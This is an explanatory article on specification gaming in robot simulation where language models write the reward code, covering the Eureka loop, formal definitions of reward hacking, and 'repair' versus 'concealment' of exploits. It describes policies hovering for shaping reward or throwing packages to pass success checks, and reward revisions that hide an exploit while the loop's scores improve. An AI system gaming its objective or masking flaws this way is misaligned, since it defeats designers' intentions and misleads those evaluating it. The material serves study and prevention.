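# Specification gaming of machine-written rewards and generated tasks in robot simulation

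## How a language model sets a robot's objective

Specification gaming, also often called reward hacking, is behaviour that scores high on a stated objective while defeating the intentions of the people who set the task, including those they left unstated. Robots that learn in simulation are prone to it because they learn by trial and error, keeping whatever behaviour raises a numerical reward. For decades, human engineers wrote the code that computes this reward. Since about 2023, language models have increasingly written it, using a one- or two-sentence description and the simulator's source code. In some systems, they also write the check for success and the practice tasks.

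### Learning from a number

Training produces a *policy*, which is a controller, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into actions such as motor commands. Most of the training happens in a *simulator*, a program that computes how bodies and joints move and collide. Falls do no damage there, thousands of copies of the robot can train at once, and the programmer can read off quantities that are hard to measure with real sensors, such as the exact distance between a fingertip and a pen.

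*Reinforcement learning* is the procedure that improves the policy. At each step the policy picks an action, the simulator works out the new state, and a *reward function* returns a number. The learning algorithm then shifts the policy towards actions that led to a larger total over the whole attempt,

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $\tau$ is the sequence of states $s$ and actions $a$, $r$ is the reward function, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy learns what the task is through this total and nothing else.

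What should the number measure? Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, start from a line in the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto: the reward tells the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Taken literally, this gives a *sparse* reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The trouble is that an untrained arm moving at random may never lift the cube even once, and then every attempt scores zero and the algorithm has nothing to work with. So practitioners write *shaped* (or dense) rewards, with graded terms for bringing the gripper near the cube, touching it, raising it a little. (Sutton and Barto break their own rule in the same book, Booth and colleagues point out, by adding a bonus for exploration.)

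A shaped reward defines the goal and also guides the learner towards it, but the guidance can distort the goal. Potential-based shaping, a known mathematical method, produces terms that leave the best policy unchanged, but terms that people add ad hoc are likely to change it.

People are not good at writing reward functions. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The team then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world where it should eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. In 53% of cases, the behaviour that maximised the expert's reward differed significantly from what the expert wanted. The experts tended to set the reward for each situation by how good it looked compared with the others, but the algorithm adds the rewards up. A generous reward for being "hungry but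 no longer thirsty", given as a step towards eating, can therefore add up over 200 steps to make standing at the water and drinking the best thing to do.

If that happens on a small grid, a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions is unlikely to go better. According to *MimicAgent* (Nayak, Parameswaran and colleagues, 2026), graduate students spend hours tuning rewards for four-legged robots. A language model that can program takes over this work by writing the reward as code. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) notes that such code runs fast and people can still read it. The model could in principle score the robot's behaviour directly at every step, but that would be far too slow for thousands of parallel simulations.

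### The reward design problem

The underlying theory is older than language models. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and the *fitness* by which its designer judges it. They used an earlier version of the same hungry-and-thirsty world, defined fitness as the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry, and tried 3,240 reward functions. Many of them did better than every reward based only on hunger. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and positive values for the two states without hunger. Fitness did not depend on thirst, yet a small penalty for it helped the agent learn to drink before eating. The penalty had to be the right size, as other rewards kept the agent from being thirsty far more of the time but did worse on fitness.

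So the best reward to learn from need not be the thing the designer cares about, and finding it becomes a search. Written out, the *reward design problem* has four parts: a world model $M$ (the simulator's states, actions and rules of change), a space $\mathcal{R}$ of possible reward functions, a learning procedure $\mathcal{A}_M$ that takes a reward and returns a policy trained in $M$, and a fitness function $F$ that gives a finished policy a score. The aim is

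$$R^{*} \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right].$$

The expectation is needed because training involves chance, so the same reward can yield a good policy in one run and a poor one in the next. Policy training, which maximises $R$, is nested inside a second optimisation, in which the designer, human or machine, changes $R$ to maximise $F$. The designer can learn the value of $F$ for a given reward only by training a policy and testing it, which takes a lot of computation.

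The formula uses the fitness function $F$ in place of the intention, and $F$ is often a poor substitute. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) prints the task descriptions and fitness functions of its 29 tasks side by side, and the gaps are easy to spot. One task is to make a humanoid "run as fast as possible", but its fitness is the distance covered, so a stumbling dash scores as well as a run over the same distance. Another asks two robot hands to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. Its fitness is 1 if the kettle's spout comes within 0.05 of the bucket, whether or not any water pours. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the fitness "may not fully align with human intent".

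Lee and colleagues make the instruction part of the problem by replacing $F$ with a score $\mathcal{S}(\pi, I)$ for how well the policy $\pi$ follows an instruction $I$. This is better in theory, but an instruction also leaves things out, and something still has to compute the score.

### Eureka, step by step

Ma and colleagues built Eureka around GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Most later systems inherit its loop, so the details are worth having.

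1. **Context.** A script extracts the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot observes. GPT-4 receives this code, the task description and some general tips on format. It does not get the *reference reward*, the human-written reward that ships with the benchmark.
2. **Candidates.** GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of one another. Each must return its total and also its separate components, say one for distance and one for speed. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
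3. **Training.** Eureka trains one policy on each working candidate, with a standard algorithm (PPO, proximal policy optimization).
4. **Selection.** It scores each policy by $F$ and keeps the reward behind the best one.
5. **Reward reflection.** A program writes a short text listing the value of every component, and of the fitness, at intervals through training. The prompt adds rules of thumb: if success stays near zero, rewrite everything; if a component barely moves, rescale it, rewrite it or drop it. GPT-4 then writes 16 new candidates from the winner and its reflection.

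Each run has five rounds, and Ma and colleagues did five runs per task, each from a fresh start, because a search like this can get stuck. This produces as many as 400 trained policies for one task. A single run took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. GPT-4's context includes only the latest reward and its reflection, so it has no record of what it wrote two rounds earlier. The automatic loop never shows it the robot moving.

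Much of the success of these methods comes from selecting among the candidate rewards a language model writes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which re-implements Eureka and 13 other methods in a common benchmark, BIRD, shows one round on a simulated arm that has to press a button. All eight candidate rewards ran without error, but the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%.

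Ma and colleagues print a full round of revision for a task in which a robot hand must turn an object to a target orientation. The first reward had one term, for closeness to the target, and the policy trained on it scored 9.29 successes in a row. Given the reflection, GPT-4 rated that term adequate and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The score rose to 10.43. However, the penalty is largest when the speed has just passed the threshold, then shrinks exponentially and has almost vanished one unit above it, so a hand that spins the object very fast is barely penalized. Each score comes from a single training run, which makes it hard to know whether the new term helped at all, but because $F$ rose, the loop had no basis for rejecting the change.

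### What the 2023 results measured

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot and reported that its rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% matches 24 of the 29 tasks, including all nine in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in another, but in the detailed results these are tasks where Eureka did better than the experts or about as well.

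The comparison also favours each side in one way. Eureka chose its rewards using the same score that the comparison used, an advantage that a fixed expert reward doesn't have. The learning algorithm's settings favoured the expert rewards, because earlier work had tuned them to suit those rewards. Neither point overturns the finding that the model could write rewards that train policies to a high $F$. Whether people would have liked the behaviour is a separate question, which Ma and colleagues addressed only in a side experiment where a person wrote the feedback.

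Later methods changed different stages of this process. Text2Reward revises rewards using a person's comments on videos, and CARD checks a new reward against stored attempts before starting a training run. REvolve and RF-Agent keep several candidates where Eureka keeps one. DrEureka also has the model choose the ranges over which friction and other physical parameters vary in training. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes systems in which coding agents run the training experiments, inspect the results and edit the training code as well as the reward. Nayak and colleagues found that Eureka generalises poorly across skills and robot bodies, and they have the model write example motions for the robot to imitate instead.

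### Whose score the loop follows

All of these systems need something to serve as $F$ during the search, but they use different sources. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* distinguishes methods by whether they have access to the benchmark's own score. Of the 12 methods it lists that learn from trained policies, nine have that access, including Eureka. The score may come from a *success check*, which is code that reads the simulator's state and determines whether the robot did the task, or from the reference reward. The reward-writing model can't read the reference reward, but the scores it produces still guide the search.

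The other loops do not receive the benchmark's score. The Reward Design Agent of Lee and colleagues instead uses a *visual judge*, a vision-language model that evaluates recordings of the trained policy. The model (GPT-5 in their experiments) first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes rewards with a component for each. After training, it reviews several attempts per policy and gives each subtask a mark between 0 and 1, with a written reason. In each round, the agent selects the reward with the highest average mark and uses the reasons to guide the next rewrite.

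Lee and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that should walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it gently to a target. Eureka's loop, with success rate as the fitness, produced a reward that led the robot to throw the package instead. The robot still passed the success check because the package reached the target. A throw and a push can produce much the same figures in Eureka's reflection, so GPT-4's successors get no sign that anything needs fixing, whereas a judge with a video can tell the two apart.

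A visual judge also has blind spots. Contact force is hard to see in a recording, so the judge can miss a simulated nurse robot hurting a patient's arm while appearing to scratch it. The two kinds of loop differ little in software. The two strongest methods in BIRD, ERA-S and ERA-U, differ only in the setting that determines whether the reference reward or the visual judge ranks the candidates.

### From intention to robot

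Between what people want and what a machine ends up doing there is a chain of substitutions:

intention → task description → fitness or success check → reward code → trained policy → real robot

Each link can lose something.

- **Intention to description:** the manner of doing the task, which people seldom write down.
- **Description to fitness:** whatever the text asks for that the chosen measurement doesn't register.
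- **Fitness to reward code:** the right order of preference, when a shaping term or a bug pays for something else.
- **Reward code to policy:** the route the reward's writer had in mind, since the learner takes any route the simulator allows.
- **Policy to robot:** whatever the behaviour owed to the simulator's version of physics.

Sometimes a task's description contradicts its fitness function. In one of the door tasks in Eureka's test set, the fitness function counts a success when the door handles are far apart, which requires the doors to be open, but the task is described as closing an open door.

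A loop like Eureka's measures only the trained policy's score on $F$. If a bug in the reward code lowers $F$, that reward will probably lose out in selection, or the bug will show up in the reflection. If a requirement was left out of $F$, the loop cannot detect the omission, and further rounds can only make the policy better at scoring without it. The loop also does not test the last link, from simulation to a real robot. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that the DrEureka team tried one of Eureka's rewards on a real four-legged Go1. Eureka had found the reward purely in simulation, with no variation of the physics and no request for safe motion, and the robot's forward speed was 0.0 metres per second.

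## What counts as gaming a specification, and as repairing it

Most policies that perform disappointingly have not gamed their specification. In one case, a real Go1 robot stood still when running a policy trained with one of Eureka's rewards. The policy may have learned a gait that worked only because of a quirk in the simulator, or a sound gait that failed on a real floor, and the result is consistent with either explanation. Telling such cases apart requires a definition of gaming that can be applied to a particular policy and a particular objective.

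In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of the roughly 60 examples they had collected, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching it. Instead of stacking the bricks, the arm flipped the red one over, which put its bottom face on top.

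In specification gaming, the same behaviour must both score high and defeat the intention. Flipping the brick did both, because it raised the bottom face without stacking the brick. An arm that stacks the brick properly but scratches the table has a different fault, because the scratch did not raise its score.

When a language model writes the reward, there are several stated objectives, and a policy can game one while failing another. Anyone who says a policy is gaming its specification therefore has to name the objective. For example, a gripper that hovers beside a cube to collect a closeness bonus games the reward code, but its success rate is zero, so a loop like Eureka's discards that reward. The humanoid that threw its package gamed the success check, and the loop kept the reward it was trained on.

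### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the idea into mathematics by assuming a true reward that captures everything people want, alongside the proxy that the policy learns from. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under reward $R$. The proxy is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

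$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Otherwise, it is unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is truly worth 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic. Two policies are enough to show the problem:

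| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward by one point and lowers the true reward by one. Now suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms, so the true reward lost by neglecting it can never exceed the true reward that comes with a gain on the proxy.

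That safety disappears once the robot can clean a room with some probability, rather than always or never. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic (proxy reward 1, true reward 1), while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten (proxy reward 0.9, true reward 1.9). The proxy reward is higher for the first robot, even though the people who live there should prefer the second.

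Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Call a reward trivial if it gives every policy the same return. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions by chance, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable with respect to a non-trivial true reward only if the two rank every policy in exactly the same order. The reason is geometric. A policy's return is a weighted sum,

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

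where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ counts how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. If two rewards rank policies differently, their weights point in different directions, so some small shift in the visit counts raises one sum and lowers the other. A set of policies with room to move in every direction contains a policy that makes that shift. Restricting attention to policies that already score close to the best on the proxy doesn't help, because that set has room to move too.

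By contrast, Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there is always a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. This guarantee does not extend to simulated robots trained with PPO, because their policies pick actions partly at random and there are infinitely many such policies. A fitness function that leaves out anything people care about is therefore almost certainly hackable, although the theorem strictly covers only worlds with finitely many states, and joint angles vary continuously.

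A proxy reward can be hackable, though, without any trained policy gaming it. Hackability is a property of the proxy and true rewards together, and training may never come near the policies that make the proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. It even counts behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, although there is no need to worry about training finding such behaviour by accident.

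### Failures that are not gaming

A policy that failed to learn, such as a humanoid that falls over immediately, is the easiest to rule out as specification gaming because it scores low even on the stated objective.

Other specifications plainly reward the wrong thing. The text of the door task describes closing a door, but its fitness function counts open ones. A policy that opens the door has not found a loophole, because anyone who read the fitness function could have predicted that behaviour. The difference between such errors and gaming is one of degree, since Krakovna and colleagues trace all specification gaming to misspecification rather than to faults in the learning algorithm. But a gamed specification usually looks reasonable for the behaviour its writer had in mind and fails on behaviour the writer never pictured.

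*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a policy does well in training but pursues the wrong goal in new situations. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking, but for robots the difference matters. For example, an arm might learn to drop blocks into a bucket that always stands on the left. If the bucket is then moved to the right, the arm may still drop them on the left. The reward was correct all along and would be low if computed in the new situation, whereas a gamed objective stays high while the robot fails at the intended task.

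Differences between the simulator and reality can lead to gaming or just to failure on the real robot. Krakovna and colleagues count exploited simulator bugs as gaming, because assumptions about physics are part of the specification even if nobody wrote them down. Their example is a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A robot that learns an ordinary trot and then slips on a real floor has not gamed the specification. The behaviour is gaming if the people who set the task would reject it on seeing it in the simulator with the forces displayed.

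### A reward with its sign reversed

If a bug turns the true reward $R$ into $-R$, the pair is as hackable as possible under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, because the two rewards rank any two policies with different returns in opposite order. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, say that optimising $-R$ is arguably not reward hacking, because $-R$ was never a sensible proxy.

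Their alternative definition starts from a *base policy*, a source of ordinary behaviour such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was the negative of total commuting time. The two correlated well under human-like driving, but optimising speed led the automated cars to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited, and the true return fell from about −2,300 to about −57,400.

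By this definition, a fully reversed reward is a bug rather than gaming, and a revision loop would probably catch it because fitness would fall sharply. Reversing one term out of five is more dangerous because the total reward may still correlate with the intended goal over ordinary behaviour. The learner can then find behaviour where the reversed term dominates.

This definition is difficult to apply to robots because someone has to choose the base policy. If the base policy is an untrained humanoid that topples over, almost any behavior that delivers a package is an improvement, so the throw would not count as hacking. The throw would count as hacking if the base policy were a recording of a person pushing the package. Choosing between them requires a judgment about what people wanted.

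### A strange gait under the instruction "walk"

On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks in the benchmark of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, even scripts that make the humanoid hop facing backwards or rock in place earn a high reference reward. Hopping is easy to classify as gaming the instruction "walk", because it isn't walking. A humanoid that puts one foot in front of the other with its arms flailing is harder to classify, because the instruction doesn't specify a gait.

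Two of the researchers behind that benchmark rated recordings separately for *completion* (whether the robot did the task) and *naturalness* (whether it did the task the way the rater expected). The two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. So the unstated part of an intention is real but less widely shared than the stated part. If the people who set the task would reject the gait on sight, it defeats their intention even if they never mentioned arms. If they disagree or have no view, the task is underspecified and there is little to game.

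To count as gaming, the flailing must also raise the score. Retraining with a penalty on arm movement can settle whether it does. If the robot can still reach the old score, the flailing was probably left over from training because nothing discouraged it. If the score drops and stays down, the arm movement was helping to produce it.

### Eureka's unlikely-looking rewards

Ma and colleagues tested whether Eureka had merely rewritten the experts' rewards in different code. On nine tasks, they computed both the Eureka reward and the expert reward at each step of training runs that used Eureka's rewards, then correlated the two. Most correlations were weak, and they tended to be lower on harder tasks. The Eureka rewards nonetheless generally produced higher fitness than the expert rewards.

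A few rewards correlated negatively with the expert's, including one for a hand that turns an object to a target orientation (−0.26) and one for an arm that opens a cabinet (−0.30). Training on these two rewards gave scores of 1.45 and 11.98, on a scale where 0 is the result of training on the bare fitness function and 1 is the result of training on the expert reward. Ma and colleagues conclude that Eureka can discover design principles that run counter to human intuition.

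In the printed code, the cabinet reward has two terms for the gripper's position, worth at most 1 each, and a term that grows exponentially as the drawer opens, reaching about 2,400 at the threshold for success. This suggests that the reward is close to a steep version of the fitness function, and there is no particular reason for it to track an expert's step-by-step guidance.

The hand's reward looks like a mistake that happened to train well. The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers, called a quaternion, and flipping the sign of all four leaves the orientation unchanged. The rotation term equals 1 when the object's numbers match the target's, but it also equals 1 when the object is half a turn away. It peaks at about 1.65 when the numbers match with every sign flipped. That is the target orientation again, so a policy can learn to reach it, though hardly by the route the code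 seems to intend. (A comment in the code gives the range of the underlying distance as 0 to 1, which is wrong, since it can go down to −1.)

Neither case is gaming on this evidence. The hand's fitness counts the target orientations the hand reached in a row, and it did reach them. A low correlation with an expert's reward shows only that the two rewards gave different guidance. Nor does a high correlation prove that a reward is safe. In the traffic case, average speed was a well-correlated proxy until a policy optimised it.

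### Ingenuity or gaming

Krakovna and colleagues place surprising solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped brick at one end and Move 37 at the other. Move 37 was the play by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts and proved pivotal against Lee Sedol. They say there is no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of solution. Surprising moves are unusually easy to judge in Go, because winning under the rules is very nearly the whole intention, so a strange move that wins is a good move. An instruction like "open the drawer" has no rules that capture its intention so fully.

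Skalse and colleagues mention a case from Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, in which better optimisation produced a cartwheel so effective that it broke the simulator. A researcher comparing learning algorithms would welcome this result, since the algorithm found more reward than anyone had before, but it is useless to an engineer who wants a robot that runs. Both people are judging the same policy, simulator and score. Whether the cartwheel counts as ingenious or as gaming therefore depends on what each person wants, which cannot be calculated from the recorded run.

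The engineer can add the missing fact to the score, which works up to a point. For the bricks, Krakovna and colleagues suggest requiring that the red brick's top face be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face line up with the blue brick's top. Each condition closes a known gap but produces a new stated objective, and whether that objective matches the intention again depends on what people meant. Judging a single case, however, requires knowing only the part of the intention that the behaviour violated. People can often name that part as soon as they see the behaviour, even if they had never thought of it before.

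### Repair and concealment

When a policy games its objective and the language model rewrites the reward, the revision is a *repair* if a measure that the revision loop never used shows that the exploit is gone. It is *concealment* if the loop's own measures improve but the exploit, or a variant of it, remains. Concealment here does not imply intent to deceive, since the model may have tried to fix the exploit with the figures it had.

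The measure outside the loop is a *held-out check*, a test of behaviour that plays no part in training or in choosing rewards. With a check aimed at the exploit, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Held-out check improves | Held-out check does not improve |
|---|---|---|
| **Loop's measure improves** | Repair, if the exploit is gone | Concealment |
| **Loop's measure does not improve** | Possible repair, which the loop discards | Failed revision |

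If an exploit was raising fitness, removing it will often lower fitness (the bottom-left cell), at least until the policy learns to score as well without it. A loop that keeps whichever reward has the highest fitness discards such repairs, but it has no corresponding filter against changes that conceal an exploit.

Concealment could arise without anyone meaning to hide anything. Suppose a four-legged robot should cross a room with a gait its real legs could survive, and fitness is the distance it covers in ten seconds. The first policy vibrates its legs and skitters 9.0 metres. The statistics show very high joint speeds, so the model adds a penalty for them. After retraining, the joints move slowly and the robot covers 9.4 metres, so both of the loop's figures have improved. But the robot now stamps, and its feet hit the floor with four times its body weight, up from one and a half times,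 which the statistics don't show because nobody recorded contact force.

The vibration was a symptom of the exploit, which was to gain distance through loads that a real machine could not bear. The penalty only reduced the reward for one way of doing that. The geometry behind the theorem of Skalse and colleagues explains why this is hard to avoid. An added penalty changes the direction of the reward, but unless the new reward ranks policies exactly as the intended reward does, some change of behaviour still raises the new reward and lowers the intended one. One should therefore identify an exploit by the requirement it breaks, because defining this one as vibrating legs would make the revision look like a repair.

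### Evidence that would tell them apart

One way to check a repair is to test it where the true reward is known. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) adds a learned correction to a flawed human-written reward, the proxy. The method trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, fits the correction to those preferences, and repeats. The correction mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the proxy rewarded too highly. In all four test environments, including the traffic simulation, the resulting policies achieved a higher true return than the reference policy.

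They then tested the repaired rewards by training new policies from different random starts and by training for longer. The new policies also did well, so the success did not depend on one lucky run. Longer training gave equal or better results in the traffic task and in a pandemic simulation. But in a task where the policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, longer training eventually lowered the true return, which shows that a reward that seems repaired can still fail under further optimisation.

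The same work includes a proof that, under strong assumptions, the repaired reward is unhackable once the policy stops changing. The guarantee covers only the trained policy and the reference policy, not others that a longer search might find. The experiments also had an advantage that robot engineers lack, because the preferences used to repair the reward were simulated from the same true reward that was later used to evaluate the results.

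Nobody has the true return for machine-written rewards, so evidence that a repair worked has to come from other tests. The one that needs the least compute involves no training, only rerunning the old, exploiting policy and scoring it under the revised reward. If its return is still close to the new policy's, the reward still favours the exploit, and the new policy may have avoided it by luck. Scripted policies serve the same purpose, as the backwards hopper did for the reference reward.

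The next step is to do several new training runs per reward, some longer than those in the loop, and record quantities that appear in neither the reward nor the fitness. For a legged robot, these would include motor torque, contact force and energy use, measured before and after the revision. A fall in joint speed with a matching rise in contact force would suggest concealment. If all the recorded quantities stay within limits that engineers set before seeing the results, that supports repair, but only for the requirements those quantities cover.

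A held-out check also stops being independent once engineers send its result back to the model or use it to choose between two revised rewards. It becomes one of the loop's own measures, and the next exploit can be a behavior it doesn't measure. Wang and colleagues, writing mostly about language models, describe this as co-adaptation, in which policies and their evaluators often converge on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them. Each further round of revision then needs a check that has not yet been used in the loop.

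## Mistakes in reward code that policies exploit

A policy can game a reward without a bug in the physics or a faulty success check. The arithmetic of the reward code is often enough. Asked to reward a robot for a task, a language model usually writes a weighted sum of shaping terms,

$$r(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, f_i(s,a),$$

where the weight $w_i$ sets what the term $f_i$ is worth in a single step. Like the grid-world agent that stood drinking at the water, a policy can gain more from a small payment at every step than from finishing the task, and no single line of the code shows how often it can collect each term.

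### Hovering beside the goal

Suppose an arm gets 0.5 for every step its gripper spends near the goal, and a single bonus of 10 for finishing the task, which ends the episode (one attempt, from reset to end). The discount factor is 0.99, the gripper starts near the goal, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. A policy that hovers until time runs out collects

$$\sum_{t=0}^{199} 0.5 \times 0.99^{t} = 0.5 \times \frac{1-0.99^{200}}{1-0.99} \approx 43.3.$$

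A policy that spends 20 steps getting into position and then finishes collects

$$0.5 \times \frac{1-0.99^{20}}{1-0.99} + 10 \times 0.99^{20} \approx 9.1 + 8.2 = 17.3.$$

The arm gives up about 34 points of closeness reward it could still have earned when it finishes. The bonus would have to exceed about 42 for finishing to earn more than hovering. An arm that hovers has therefore learned this reward correctly, and longer training will only make it hover more reliably.

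Without a time limit, a reward of $w$ per step is worth $w/(1-\gamma)$ in total, which here is 50 at a discount factor of 0.99. At 0.95, hovering is worth 10, the same as the bonus. At 0.85 it is worth 3.3, so the arm does better to finish. The same reward code can therefore be exploitable or safe depending on the discount factor, which is not part of that code. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used all three values for different combinations of robot benchmark and learning algorithm.

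Policies commonly exploit a reward by staying in a place where they keep earning it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns a coverage reward by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously. In a tomato-watering world that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato, but the proxy also rewards being at the sprinkler. The best policy under the proxy walks to the sprinkler and stays there.

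### Rewarding progress instead of position

Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues set out in 1999, removes this exploit. It adds to the task's own reward the term

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ is the state before a step, $s'$ the state after it, and $\Phi$, the *potential*, is a score for how promising a state is. The policy gets credit for moving to a better state and loses it again on moving back.

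In the hovering example, let $\Phi$ be 5 near the goal, 0 elsewhere, and 0 once the episode is over. An arm that arrives from further away gains 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 straight away, so the term still guides it. Each step of hovering then adds 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05, and leaving costs 5. Over an episode of $T$ steps everything in the middle cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

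The right-hand side depends only on where the episode started, so every policy gets the same total from the shaping. Which policy is best therefore depends only on the task's own reward.

| Policy | 0.5 per step near the goal | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Hover for 200 steps | 43.3 | −5.0 |
| Finish after 20 steps | 17.3 | 3.2 |

The guarantee for potential-based shaping covers only the best policy, which training may not find. Shaping also preserves any mistakes in the task's own reward. If the code gives the bonus of 10 for the wrong event, shaping will guide the robot toward that event.

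Machine-written rewards rarely have this form. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, point out that the rewards they generated leave out the discount correction and may contain parts that don't fit it, such as penalties for standing still. The prompts used in these systems don't steer the model toward this form either. The prompt that Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 lists the usual ingredients as the distance from gripper to object, the difference between the object's state and its goal, and a penalty on large actions, none of which compares one step with the step before. The prompt also omits the discount factor, which GPT-4 would need to write $F$ correctly.

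Human experts don't always use the form either. Among the expert rewards that Xie and colleagues print, the one for turning on a faucet comes closest, because it stores the handle's previous angle and rewards the change. But it passes each change through the function tanh, which flattens large values. Turning the handle forward by one radian in ten equal steps earns about 9.9 from this term, while turning it back in one step loses only about 4.8, so in principle a policy could gain reward by moving the handle back and forth. The incentive to do this is small, because the same reward gives 10 per step once the faucet is on.

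### Three kinds of faulty first draft

Wang, Tang and colleagues audited rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, wrote in one attempt with no feedback from training. Their core tasks are nine grid worlds in which an agent turns, steps forward, picks up keys and opens doors. They used simulated robots (two reaching arms, a two-legged runner and a one-legged hopper) only to test where the approach stops working.

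In one grid world, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded in 58.3% of episodes with the one-shot rewards, compared with 2.3% with no shaping and 100% with a human-written reward. Success varied widely depending on which reward the model wrote. When Wang and colleagues kept one reward fixed and retrained from ten random starts, success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, but across ten different rewards it was 47.5 points. In a small world with a strip of lava, shaping lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2%.

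The audit sorts the faulty rewards into two common classes and a rarer one. The first is *reward flooding*, where small payments at every step add up to more than the task is worth. One reward gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding about 5% of the time. Another, simplified here, paid the agent for carrying the key:

```python
if just_picked_up_key:          # happens once
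    shaped_reward += 0.2
if just_opened_door:            # happens once
    shaped_reward += 0.25
if has_key and not door_open:   # happens at every step
    shaped_reward += 0.01
```

The reward is given at every step the agent carries the key, so carrying it aimlessly for 25 steps gives as much reward as opening the door. An early test run with this reward reached 29% success, which rose to 99% after three rounds of revision. A bonus given only once can't accumulate this way, though Wang and colleagues note that it can still change which route the agent takes.

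The second class is misreading the simulator's interface. In these grid worlds action 0 means "turn left", 1 means "turn right" and 2 means "move forward", but the model sometimes took the numbers for compass directions. An invented example shows the effect:

```python
if action == 1:                 # meant as "go right", but turns on the spot
    shaped_reward += 0.05
```

An agent trained on this reward would learn to spin. Other rewards read fields that the simulator doesn't document. These errors depended on the prompt. When it described every action and field, all the rewards passed an automatic check for undocumented fields and invalid action numbers. But such a check would also pass the spinning reward, because 1 is a valid action number.

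*Weak shaping* is the rare class. The bonus is so small that it gives the learner almost no guidance, as in this invented line:

```python
if just_opened_door:
    shaped_reward += 0.001
```

Weak shaping isn't gaming, and Wang and colleagues found it hard to distinguish from a failure of the learning algorithm. They describe their audit as qualitative and don't give a rate for each class, so it shows that these mistakes recur but not how often they would affect robots.

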